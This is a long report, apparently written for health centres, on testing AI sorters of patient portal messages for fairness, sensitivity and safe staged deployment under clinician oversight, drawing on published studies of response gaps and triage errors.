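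Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply, and 3.7 points less likely to get one from the intended clinician. These figures allow for differences in patients' health, the time of sending, and the practice and clinician they wrote to. The researchers then used about 990,000 messages in English to estimate how much of each gap came from the message's topic and how much from the way the patient wrote it.

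| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Share due to content | Share due to writing style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black and White patients | 5.7% | 48.0% |
| Hispanic and White patients | Below zero (content narrowed the gap) | 34.9% |
| High school and college education | 12.7% | 60.5% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 10.1% | 42.8% |

The greeting mattered most. Intended clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name, but 25.7% of those with no greeting. Length also mattered, and intended clinicians answered 49.7% of the longest messages (over 200 words).

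Some of this may be reasonable. Staff could take "Dear Dr. Tang" as a request for Dr. Tang in particular, and Tang told CNN that a long message may describe a more complicated problem, according to the Israeli ynet news report *שלחתם הודעה לרופא*. The study measured content by sorting messages into 20 topics, so a mild and a severe symptom could count as the same content. If patients write more about severe symptoms, part of the effect of severity would look like an effect of style. ynet also reports that the link between style and replies held within each of the five most common topics, which makes it less likely that topics alone explain it.

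The study covers one health system, and its analysis of style leaves out messages in other languages. It is cross-sectional, meaning it compares existing messages without changing anything, so it cannot prove that style caused the difference. It also does not show that anyone was harmed, because a nurse may have been the right person to reply.

*Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of nearly the same size at Boston Medical Center, whose patients have more similar incomes. Black patients were 3.95 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from an attending physician and 3.01 points more likely to get one from a nurse, while overall reply rates differed little.

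Emergency departments have better evidence on missed urgency because researchers can compare the priority a nurse assigned with the care the patient turned out to need. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits in which staff gave 3.3% of patients too low a priority, and did so about 19% more often for Black patients than for White patients. A centre could audit portal messages in the same way by having clinicians label a sample for urgency and checking how long each group's urgent messages waited.

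Some of the delay arises because some clinics answer everybody more slowly, not because of how staff judge a message, and a sorter will not fix that. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied Mass General Brigham's messages from 2021. Patients who preferred Spanish got a reply within one business day 58.0% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those who preferred English. Adjusting for patients' characteristics, neighbourhoods and when they wrote cut this gap to 5.7 percentage points, and also adjusting for the clinic cut it to 4.1.

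### What a sorter learns from past decisions

The easiest way to train a sorter is on what staff did with old messages, but the sorter may then learn to favour the writing styles that staff favoured. Thresholds can make the difference in treatment larger than it was among staff. Suppose a developer trains a sorter to predict from the greeting alone which messages the physician answered. It would score messages at 0.387 if they open with the physician's name and 0.257 if they have no greeting. With a threshold of 0.3, the physician would receive every message of the first kind and none of the second, so a difference of 13 percentage points would become one of 100.

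The effect would be much smaller in a real sorter, which has many other clues. But it can occur even if the sorter has no information about race, and removing race from the inputs is a weak safeguard anyway. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from measurements such as vital signs alone. Free text probably reveals more.

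New labels from clinicians should reduce the problem. If clinicians label messages by what the patient needs, a greeting no longer predicts the label, and the model is unlikely to learn to rely on it. But clinicians may also underrate short or badly spelt messages, and then the sorter would look fair in tests because the labels contain the same error. Hiding names, greetings and signatures from the labellers removes some of the cues that could bias them. A centre can check whether the remaining cues, such as length and spelling, affect the labels by giving some labellers the original message and others a rewritten version.

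### Comparing sensitivity between groups

The most direct test is to calculate sensitivity separately by language, race, age, insurance and disability. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* defines equal performance as equal sensitivity and equal false alarm rates across groups. Comparing only the share of messages flagged is misleading because groups write about different things, so even a perfect sorter would flag different shares of their messages. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* (Kim, Fazal and colleagues, 2026) found that White patients at Stanford's eye clinics asked more often about surgery, while other patients asked more often about refills, insurance and glaucoma.

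Small numbers are the main difficulty. The approximate margin of error for a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* urgent messages is

1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

With 30 urgent messages and a sensitivity of 85%, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 98%. Black patients sent 3.7% of the messages in the Mass General Brigham study, according to HealthDay's *factors identified in disparities of response to patient messages* (2026). The table shows how many messages clinicians would have to read to test a group that sends that share of messages, if 2% of the group's messages were urgent.

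| Urgent messages from the group | Margin of error at 85% sensitivity | Messages to read, sampling the whole inbox | Messages to read, sampling only this group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 13 points | about 41,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 7 points | about 135,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 5 points | about 270,000 | 10,000 |

Oversampling is therefore the only practical way to test a small group. At the labelling costs used earlier, having two clinicians read 10,000 messages would cost about $17,000. Reading a larger share of the flagged messages would reduce the number of messages needed, but the results would then have to be weighted, which widens the margin of error.

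Merging small groups into one can hide worse sorting for one of them. Only 114 of the 4,817 patients in the Stanford study were Black, and Kim and colleagues' main comparison by race combined them with every other patient not recorded as White. Black patients made up less than 5% of that combined group. If a sorter's sensitivity were 20 percentage points lower for Black patients alone, and they sent the same share of the group's urgent messages, sensitivity for the whole group would fall by less than one point.

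A small sample can also make an unfair tool look fair. In *P-WIN deployment*, software that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate had a sensitivity of 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), so the paper reports that the software "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The published confidence intervals suggest that the true gap could be anything from zero to about 50 percentage points. A committee should decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate, and approve the sorter only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in five language models used for emergency triage, set its fairness limits before testing any model.

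Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if no gap exists. A surprising result needs repeating on new messages before anyone changes the sorter.

Age deserves as much attention as race. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of AI diagnosis for emergency patients, each of four systems performed about equally well across races and languages but worse the older the patient was. Disability is harder to test because records often have no single field for it. Requests for accommodations, such as a sign language interpreter, identify some patients with disabilities. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, the source of the benchmark for ordering messages by urgency, includes no detailed analysis of demographic bias and recommends investigating it before anyone uses such models.

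### Rewriting the same message

The second test is to change how messages are written, but not their clinical content, and count how often the labels change. It doesn't require extra messages from small patient groups. An invented message about a possible blood clot shows the kinds of change to try.

| Change | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | Dear Dr. Lee, since yesterday my left calf has been swollen and painful. Should I be worried? Thank you. |
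| No greeting or thanks | Since yesterday my left calf has been swollen and painful. Should I be worried? |
| Shorter | Left calf swollen and painful since yesterday |
| Misspelt | Dear Dr. Lee, since yesturday my left caf has been swolen and painfull. Shoud I be woried? Thank you. |
| Hesitant | Dear Dr. Lee, sorry to bother you, but since yesterday my left calf has been swollen and painful, I think. Should I be worried? Thank you. |

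Clinicians should confirm that each version deserves the same label as the original. The centre should also run the unchanged messages twice, because language models sometimes give different answers to the same text, as GPT-4 did in the kidney study.

Because the test compares each message with a shortened version of itself, it can detect fairly small effects. Suppose a sorter flags 170 of 200 urgent messages. When the messages are shortened, 14 lose their flag and 4 gain one, so sensitivity falls from 85% to 80%. If shortening made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. To detect the same five-point difference reliably between two separate groups of patients, a centre would need about 900 urgent messages from each group.

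#### Experiments with medical language models

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides a template for such tests. It used a language model to produce 800 versions of patient cases, changing the patient's gender or the style or format of the text. It then collected 7,200 human answers and 28,800 model answers to questions about treatment, so that changes in the models' answers could be compared with changes in people's.

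*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on a larger scale. It tested five language models on 6,232 scenarios, and ten physicians judged 2,454 of the same scenarios. The models and physicians judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original text counted as the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. When the descriptions were more colourful and emotional, accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B.

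Those drops may be somewhat inflated, because the changes of tone covered only two of the four collections of cases and the baseline may have included easier ones. Gourabathina and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis, which compared each rewritten case with its original and kept only cases where the physicians' majority view had not changed. Averaged over changes of both gender and tone, accuracy changed as follows.

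| Rater | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 points |

Physicians were bound to look consistent here, because the researchers had excluded the cases on which physicians changed their minds. The differences between the models are more useful. MedGemma was highly consistent but had the lowest initial accuracy, so consistency alone is not a reason to buy a model. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the cases were forum posts, exam questions and written summaries, so a centre would have to repeat the test with its own sorting system and portal messages.

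*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) shows why a rewriting test needs a neutral change for comparison. The audit varied details such as language and insurance. With a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the triage level changed in 5.40% of cases when the patient did not speak English or needed an interpreter, and in 6.25% when the patient was described as an English speaker. The percentages fit a test of 352 cases, which would make them 19 and 22 changes. This model seems to react to almost any added detail, which is a different fault from treating some patients worse. Without the English-speaker comparison, the 5.40% could be mistaken for bias.

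In the same audit, giving the patient commercial insurance lowered the triage level in 7.67% of cases and raised it in 0.85%. For uninsured patients, the figures were 3.98% and 1.70%. Few people would have predicted that insured patients would lose priority more often, so a centre should test changes in both directions, not only those it expects to do harm.

A rewriting test cannot replace the comparison between groups, because it covers only the differences that somebody thought of and cannot restore a symptom that a patient left out. Missing symptoms may partly explain why the language models did so badly on the real Medicaid messages.

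### Other languages, relatives and patients who never write

Only about 1% of the messages in the Mass General Brigham sample were in a language other than English, which probably understates demand. Rotenstein and colleagues found that 17.1% of patients who preferred Spanish sent a message in 2021, compared with 44.4% of those who preferred English. When a centre decides that a language is too rare to test, messages in that language may be rare because those patients find the portal hard to use.

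A centre can test the sorter in another language by having professionals translate a few hundred labelled messages, then comparing the sorter's labels on the two versions. This shows whether the sorter works in that language at all. It will probably overstate performance on real messages, which contain slang, misspellings and sentences that switch between languages, so bilingual clinicians should also label whatever real messages exist. If the centre translates messages before sorting them, it has to test the translation and the sorter together. Until the sorter passes in a language, messages in that language should go straight to staff who can read it or work with an interpreter.

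Messages from relatives need their own test. Parents write for children, and adult children write for parents who may be too ill or confused to write themselves. TechTarget's *Health disparities persist in patient portal signups, messaging* reports that the Mass General Brigham researchers counted writing on a patient's behalf as a feature of writing style. In sorting, that feature can be clinically important. "Mum has been confused since this morning" may describe an emergency, and if the daughter sends it from her own account, the sorter may combine it with her age and medications instead of her mother's. A simple test is to change "I can't lift my arm" to "my father can't lift his arm" and check that the message is still flagged.

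None of these tests includes patients who do not use the portal. TechTarget describes a study of 72,417 patients at two academic medical centres, in which 76.1% of White patients had activated their portal accounts, compared with 57.6% of Asian, 57% of Black and 55% of Hispanic patients. The gaps persisted even within the most affluent neighbourhoods. Other channels still reach many of these patients. *Engagement and Retention in Precision Public Health* followed 18,154 patients contacted through a portal. Black patients were 44% less likely to respond there, but 29% more likely to be reached by telephone or post.

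If a centre moves two nurses from the phone line to the messages its sorter flags, portal users get help faster but callers wait longer. The sorter's sensitivity for each group stays the same, so the centre should also measure telephone waiting times before and after the change. Helping patients enrol in the portal during clinic visits, in their own language, would move some callers to it, though TechTarget notes that this also takes staff.

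### What to do about a gap

If one group's messages are sorted worse, the centre can retrain the sorter with more urgent messages from that group. This works best when the training data contained too few examples of how these patients write. But such messages are scarce, and the centre needs some of them for testing. Retraining on biased labels would reinforce the bias, and a centre that buys its sorter may have to wait for the supplier to retrain it. If rewriting tests show that greetings are the cause, it is quicker to remove them before messages reach the sorter. Either change can alter results for all patients, so the centre has to repeat all its tests afterwards.

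Changing the threshold is faster. Suppose a group sends 1,000 messages, 20 of them urgent, and the sorter catches 14 of the urgent ones with 30 false alarms. At a lower threshold it catches 17 with 90 false alarms. Sensitivity rises from 70% to 85%, with 20 more false alarms for each extra urgent message caught. That is worthwhile if the committee considers a miss more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the threshold is lowered for everybody, the sorter flags more messages across the whole inbox and the gap may remain. If it is lowered for one group, nurses may come to distrust that group's flags, and a threshold that depends on race needs legal advice because it could break the ban on discrimination.

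Calibration helps decide whether a separate threshold makes sense. If messages from Spanish speakers that score 0.02 are urgent 5% of the time, the sorter underestimates their risk, and correcting the scores treats those patients the same as everyone else. If the scores are calibrated but the sorter cannot distinguish the group's urgent messages from its routine ones, a lower threshold mostly adds false alarms.

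The third option is to have staff read the group's messages before the sorter ranks them. This is practical for a group defined by language. In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, patients who preferred Spanish sent 0.9% of message threads. At a centre with 8,000 messages a day, that would be about 75 messages, or an hour and a quarter of reading at one minute each. Medicaid patients sent 7.9%, which would take more than ten hours a day. Separating messages by race would be hard to defend even if staff had the time. Staff triage also has gaps, and a separate queue that nobody opens until the afternoon would leave these patients worse off than an imperfect sorter would. The centre would have to set a maximum wait for that queue, no longer than the usual wait for a flagged message.

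## Going live and keeping clinicians in charge of messages

A sorter that passes every test on stored messages can still fail in a live inbox. It may label a message before the attached photograph has uploaded, or take ten minutes to label one on a busy Monday morning. Staff may also read a message differently if they see its label first. A centre can find these problems at low risk by launching in steps, each giving the software a little more control over how messages are handled. Before the launch, the committee should write down the condition for passing each step, because a team that has got used to a tool tends to find reasons to keep using it.

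### Launching in steps

| Step | What changes for staff | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nothing | The centre can account for every message, and sensitivity and daily flags are within the committee's limits |
| Labels visible to one team | Staff see a label beside each message | Staff notice and correct nearly all seriously wrong labels |
| Reordering | Flagged messages move to the top | Urgent messages wait less than before, and no unflagged message exceeds the maximum wait |
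| Routing | Some messages go to non-clinical staff | Clinicians who reread the routed messages find overlooked symptoms no more often than the committee's limit |
| Wider use | More clinics join, a few at a time | Each new clinic passes a short silent run of its own |

#### The silent run

*STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI in pathology laboratories, defines a silent trial as running a frozen system on live data with its predictions hidden from clinicians. "Frozen" means nobody changes the model, its instructions or the threshold during the trial. The paper cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

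The centre should first check that the number of messages patients sent equals the number the sorter labelled plus the number it passed to the fallback pool, the staffed pool for messages it cannot classify. At 8,000 messages a day, a sorter that loses one in 1,000 loses eight a day. These losses harm nobody during the silent run, because staff still receive every message, but they could cause harm once routing begins.

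*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's health, recommends using a silent phase to test data availability, timing, calibration and the volume of alerts. A centre should count flags by the hour as well as by the day, because a nurse could manage 40 flags spread over a shift but not 40 at 8 a.m.

Clinicians also need to label enough live messages to measure sensitivity. If a pool receives 500 messages a day and 2% are urgent, 200 urgent messages take 20 days to arrive. Most centres will read a weighted sample, as for the test set, instead of every message. Reviewers will sometimes find an urgent message that nobody has opened yet, so they need a quick way to alert the clinic.

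*AI as an intervention* explains that silent trials measure a model's behaviour without influencing clinical decisions. They therefore cannot show how staff will react to the sorter, such as whether nurses will trust its flags too much or ignore them. That only becomes clear once staff can see the flags.

#### Labels visible to one team at Duke

Duke's endocrinology division had reached the second step by February 2026. Its nurses saw a predicted category before opening each message, and DIHI was working with Epic to automatically route scheduling requests, forms and prior authorisations (requests for an insurer's approval). These categories are sensible to start with because they seldom need clinical judgement.

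The reported fall in turnaround, from about three days to one, is weak evidence that the labels helped. DIHI presents it as something the team observed, without giving dates, the number of messages or the method. DIHI also does not say whether turnaround ended when a nurse opened the message, when she replied or when the patient's problem was solved. There was no comparison with another clinic.

Clearing a backlog could explain the whole change. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of messages waiting divided by the number that arrive each day. Suppose 100 messages arrive each working day, which fits DIHI's description of hundreds a week. With 300 waiting, the average wait is three days. If nurses clear 200 of them in a few days of overtime, the wait falls to one day and stays there as long as they keep up with new messages, even if they work no faster. The labels may have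 helped them catch up by letting them handle similar requests in batches, but a temporary extra nurse would also have helped. To separate the effect of the labels from that of clearing a backlog, Duke's formal evaluation would need the size of the backlog, the number of nurses on duty and the messages each nurse handled per hour, before and after the labels appeared.

Duke Health has its own oversight framework for clinical algorithms, ABCDS. According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, the framework has four phases with checkpoints, and one phase is a silent evaluation. DIHI does not mention whether the message sorter went through ABCDS.

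Duke's nurses can sort their list by predicted category, so Duke's second step already includes some reordering. To test labels alone, a centre should switch off this sorting for the first few weeks.

#### Reordering, routing and wider use

Routing takes the longest to test. Ruling out a rate of one overlooked urgent symptom per 1,000 messages requires auditing about 3,000 messages, as in the Northern California example. A clinic that routes 200 messages a week would need 15 weeks to collect that many. Small clinics could pool their results if the same kind of staff receive the messages in each.

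*Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes the staged rollout, across five emergency departments, of software that estimated the risk that COVID-19 patients would deteriorate. The software began running silently on 25 November 2020. Its output became visible in one department at a time, starting on 8 December, after 13 days of silent running, and ending on 23 February 2021, after 90 days. Clinicians received live training before they saw the output, and the team reported results separately for the silent and visible periods.

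Introducing the sorter to clinics at different times also provides a comparison. If waits fall in the clinics that have the sorter but not in those that don't have it yet, a change in season or message volume is unlikely to be the cause. The order of clinics should be random where possible, because enthusiastic clinics tend to volunteer first.

Each step also needs a condition for returning to the previous one. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. For software that routes messages, going back a step means sending all messages to the clinical pool again while the software continues to label them.

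### What meaningful oversight requires

A committee needs a testable definition of "a human in the loop". Suppliers often promise this, but the phrase could describe a nurse who reads every message in full or one who clicks "accept" 300 times a day with little checking.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A qualified person reads the message | For a sample of closed messages that mention symptoms, the log shows that somebody with the authority to assess symptoms opened each one before anyone closed it |
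| She has enough time and the original text | The expected number of messages fits within her shift, and her screen shows the patient's own words and attachments |
| She can override the sorter in one step | One click sends a message to the clinical queue or moves it to the top, and it gets there |
| She can stop the system | On every shift, a named person can switch the sorter off without calling the supplier, and staff have practised doing it |

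The time requirement is the easiest to calculate and probably the one centres most often ignore. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an "alert budget", such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift. A nurse who has six hours for messages and needs two minutes for each can read 180. If the sorter sends her 250, she has to read faster or leave 70 for the next shift.

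Logs can show whether staff are rushing. *Never terse, always on* (Lubell, 2024) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana measures the time between opening a message and sending the reply. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word message takes 25 seconds to read, so a nurse who regularly closes such messages after five seconds is not reading them. A long time is much weaker evidence that she read the message, since she may have been answering the telephone.

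Override rates are harder to interpret. If nurses correct only 1% of labels, either the sorter is very good or the nurses have stopped checking. Comparing rates between groups of staff can help explain them. *A testable framework* gives the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts while a junior physician accepts most, which could indicate a training problem or poor alerts.

Planting errors is a more direct way to measure how often staff correct wrong labels. The centre creates messages from fictional patients, mislabels some of the messages and counts how many of those the staff correct. Staff should know that such messages exist, but not which ones they are. If nurses correct 45 of 50 wrong labels, the true correction rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The centre should plant unflagged emergencies as well as false alarms, because missed emergencies are the errors overseers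 most need to catch.

The override must be quick. If a nurse has to choose a reason from a menu of 20 before she can move a message, she will sometimes leave it where it is. The software should let her move the message first and ask for the reason afterwards. Staff also need to know when to disagree with the software. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* argues that nurses must understand an algorithm's limits well enough to challenge recommendations that do not fit the patient.

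#### Texas Health's sign-off rule

Texas Health Physicians Group enforces human review through its record system, according to Pierce in *Patient Portal Messages Spiked After 2020; AI May Help*. A "hard stop" requires physicians to open, review and individually sign off on each message before it goes to the patient. This prevents physicians from accidentally sending an unread draft and records who was responsible.

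The sign-off rule protects patients from bad replies more than from bad sorting, because it takes effect only when somebody is ready to answer and does nothing for a message still waiting unopened. Texas Health's software also identifies messages that medical assistants could handle, and Pierce does not explain whether physicians sign off those replies too. Delegating saves physicians much less time if they must, but otherwise the rule covers only the messages that reach a physician.

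### Three ways to divide the reading

Staff can read every message, only the flagged ones, or a sample. The Medicaid study described earlier provides figures for comparing these options. Its better screen flagged 729 of every 1,000 clinical messages and missed 12 of about 82 hazards. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* did not measure clinicians' time, so the two minutes per message used here is an assumption.

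| What clinicians read, per 1,000 messages | Messages read | Hours | Hazards among messages they read | Hazards among messages they don't read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 1,000 | 33.3 | 82.5 | 0 |
| Flagged messages only | 729 | 24.3 | 70.5 | 12 |
| Flagged messages and a random 10% of the rest | 756 | 25.2 | 71.7 | 10.8 |
| A random 10% of all messages | 100 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 74.2 |

Reading only the flagged messages saves nine hours, but the 271 unflagged messages contain 12 hazards. Clinicians would find one hazard for every 45 minutes they spent reading the unflagged messages, compared with one about every 21 minutes among the flagged ones. Few committees would consider 45 minutes too long to spend finding a patient in danger, so clinicians using this screen should read every message.

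Reading every unflagged message promptly is hard to justify when a sorter distinguishes messages well, though somebody still has to read them eventually. In the UCLA pilot, by the estimate given earlier, about 9,794 of every 10,000 messages had no flag, and 35 of those were urgent. Staff would have to read about 280 unflagged messages to find one urgent message, which would take more than nine hours.

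For the same reason, reading just the flagged Medicaid messages saves nine hours only if a clerk or an automatic reply handles the rest. The centre saves no time if a nurse answers them later in the day.

Whichever arrangement a centre chooses, it should also check a random sample of messages to estimate how often the sorter misses something. Sampling alone would not protect patients, because a random 10% of all messages would include only about eight of the 82 hazards. The other 74 patients would depend entirely on the software.

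A compromise is to read flagged messages in full and skim the rest for danger signs. At 30 seconds each, skimming 271 messages takes 2.3 hours, which brings the total to 26.6 hours. This is almost seven hours less than reading everything in full, and a qualified person still sees every message.

Even a weak sorter can help a team that reads every message decide which to read first. In the Medicaid study, 120 of the 2,000 messages were flagged by at least seven of the 13 tools, and 30 of those, or one in four, described hazards. Among messages flagged by no more than one tool, one in 24 did.

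### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

All of these arrangements rely on a person who reads a message to notice the software's mistakes. The best evidence on whether people do, which comes from tools that draft replies, is discouraging.

Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was a simulation, and physicians might take more care with real patients. But they had to review each draft before "sending" it, as a rule like Texas Health's requires. Such a rule ensures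 that someone is responsible for each reply, but that person may still miss an error in it.

A faster way of making corrections can introduce new errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye specialists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took the doctors less effort than editing the text themselves, but it was less precise and introduced more errors. A sorter that lets nurses relabel 20 messages at once could cause a similar problem, because they might relabel one urgent message along with the other 19.

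#### From drafts to labels

Staff should be less likely to accept a wrong label than a wrong draft reply, because relying on a label saves less effort. A nurse who sees "refill" beside a message still has to read it to answer it, whereas a physician can send a finished draft as it is. However, a physician can see a faulty draft and check it, while an unflagged message shows the nurse nothing to check, and the nurse may reach it at the end of a long shift.

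A study of mammograms comes closer to sorting, because the radiologists saw a suggested category. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

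These drops overstate the harm compared with having no software, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Assigning a mammogram category can also be harder than deciding whether a patient with chest pain needs a call. But the study shows that experience offers only partial protection, so a centre should not exempt senior nurses from planted-error tests.

No published study appears to have measured how carefully staff read messages that a sorter left unflagged. If they read those messages less carefully, they could miss enough hazards to cancel out the sorter's benefit. Suppose nurses without a sorter recognise 95% of the hazards they read, or about 78 of the 82 in every 1,000 Medicaid messages. With the sorter, they still recognise 95% of the 70.5 flagged hazards but only 60% of the 12 unflagged ones, because they expect those messages to be harmless. The total falls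 to about 74. Even if the flags helped them recognise every flagged hazard, the total would still be slightly below 78. These recognition rates are invented, but they show that a sorter can lead staff to overlook more hazards even when they read every message.

A centre can measure this itself during the second step of the launch. The software hides the label on a random half of messages. Clinicians later check a sample from each half for overlooked symptoms, without knowing which half each message came from. If nurses overlook more symptoms when they can see the labels, the centre could show only the flags for urgent messages, or hide all labels until the nurse has opened the message.

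#### Workload

Studies of drafts also show why a centre should measure time across all messages, including those where the tool was no help. At Columbia University Irving Medical Center, clinicians who used Epic's drafts replied 29.5% faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Yet average response times rose by 8.6% after the centre introduced the tool, and after-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may have used the drafts mostly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, and spent time reading and rejecting the other drafts.

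*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covered 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

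A label takes about a second to read, so sorting should add less work than drafting. The extra work comes from correcting wrong labels, and common small corrections may take more time in total than rare serious ones. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Poursoltan and colleagues found this pattern in physicians' edits to drafts. Edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

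Drafting tools also seem to make their worst mistakes on clinical questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. According to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, the models tested tended to go straight to a diagnosis without asking the follow-up questions a physician would, but did fairly well on scheduling and refills. This supports starting automation with administrative messages, as Duke planned, though a sorter still has to recognise those messages.

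### Should non-clinical staff close messages?

The argument for letting clerks close messages is that many contain nothing clinical. A nurse who spends one minute on each of 1,000 requests for forms and appointments loses almost 17 hours she could have spent on patients with symptoms. A patient who only wants to move an appointment also gets an answer sooner from the person who controls the schedule.

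Health system leaders make a similar case for delegation. Brett Oliver, Baptist Health's chief medical information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff who triage messages should have protocols that let them answer some themselves. At Ochsner, Lubell reports, care teams with access to the chart and an AI draft can handle the vast majority of patients' comments. Both arguments support letting nurses close messages more than letting clerks do so, because Oliver was talking about staff working "to the top of their license" and Ochsner sends questions beyond a nurse's level to the physician.

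One objection to letting clerks close messages is that it removes the last chance for someone to notice a symptom. State practice laws also limit what clerks may decide, and patients may not realise that nobody with clinical training has read their message.

The disagreement largely depends on how often closed messages contain symptoms that the clerk overlooked, which a centre can measure. If one closed message in 1,000 does, a nurse who skims them at 30 seconds each finds one about every eight hours. If one in 50 does, she finds one every 25 minutes. A committee could reasonably let clerks close messages without a nurse reading them in the first case but not in the second.

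Until a centre has that figure, it can let clerks close messages in a short list of categories, such as directions, forms and changes of appointment, while a nurse skims each one the same day. Any message that mentions a symptom, a medicine or feeling unwell should go to a nurse, without the clerk having to judge whether it is serious. If the patient writes again within a few days, the new message should go to the clinical pool, because the first answer may have missed what the patient was asking.

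### When the software fails or staff are away

A fallback pool, which holds the messages the sorter cannot classify, needs its own staff. If a centre receives 8,000 messages a day and the sorter cannot classify 5% of them, the pool gets 400. At two minutes each, those take more than 13 hours, or a full working day for about two nurses. Leaving the pool unopened because nobody has time is more dangerous than mislabelling messages, since a mislabelled message still goes to somebody.

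The same pool could not cope if the sorter failed completely, because reading all 8,000 messages would take 267 hours. During an outage, each message should therefore go to the clinical pool of the department the patient last visited, which a simple rule can do without AI. Clinics that have moved nurses to other work since adopting the sorter need a plan for bringing them back.

Partial failures are harder to notice. If the sorter treats an error as "not urgent", the inbox looks normal, only with fewer flags. Three precautions help:

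- A message without a label after two minutes goes to the clinical pool automatically.
- Every ten minutes the system sends itself a test message about chest pain, and an alarm sounds if no flag appears.
- After an outage, staff read the messages that arrived during it, or the sorter labels them before normal ranking resumes.

Staff should practise switching the sorter off for an hour on an ordinary day. The centre will learn whether the person on duty knows how to switch it off, how long messages then take to reach the right pool and whether any get lost.

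When a clinician is away, messages can go unread without anyone noticing. John Chelico, CommonSpirit Health's chief medical information officer, told Becker's that the inbox belongs to a team, not to a single clinician. Sending messages to a role, such as the cardiology nurse on duty, is safer than sending them to a named physician who may be on holiday. But in a shared inbox, no one person has to open a given message, so one person on each shift should be responsible for flagged messages. If that person has not opened one within 15 minutes, the system should alert a second person, and after 30 minutes the physician on call. The same steps should apply at night and on weekends, or the centre should tell patients plainly that nobody reads messages then.

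### What patients are told

Most patients care more about who will read their message, and when, than about which software ranks it. Pierce cites an American Medical Association toolkit that recommends telling patients how long a reply takes for each type of message. A centre could state that it answers appointment requests within one working day and medical questions within two. It could also tell patients with chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness to call the emergency number instead. The centre should publish times that it meets for nearly all messages, not its median reply times.

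The notice should also mention that software helps decide which messages staff read first and whether a clerk may answer them. Patients who know that scheduling requests go to a clerk have a reason to put symptoms in a separate medical message. The notice must not promise that "your doctor reads every message" if that is no longer true. An automatic receipt can also mislead, because "we have received your message" may sound as if somebody has read it.

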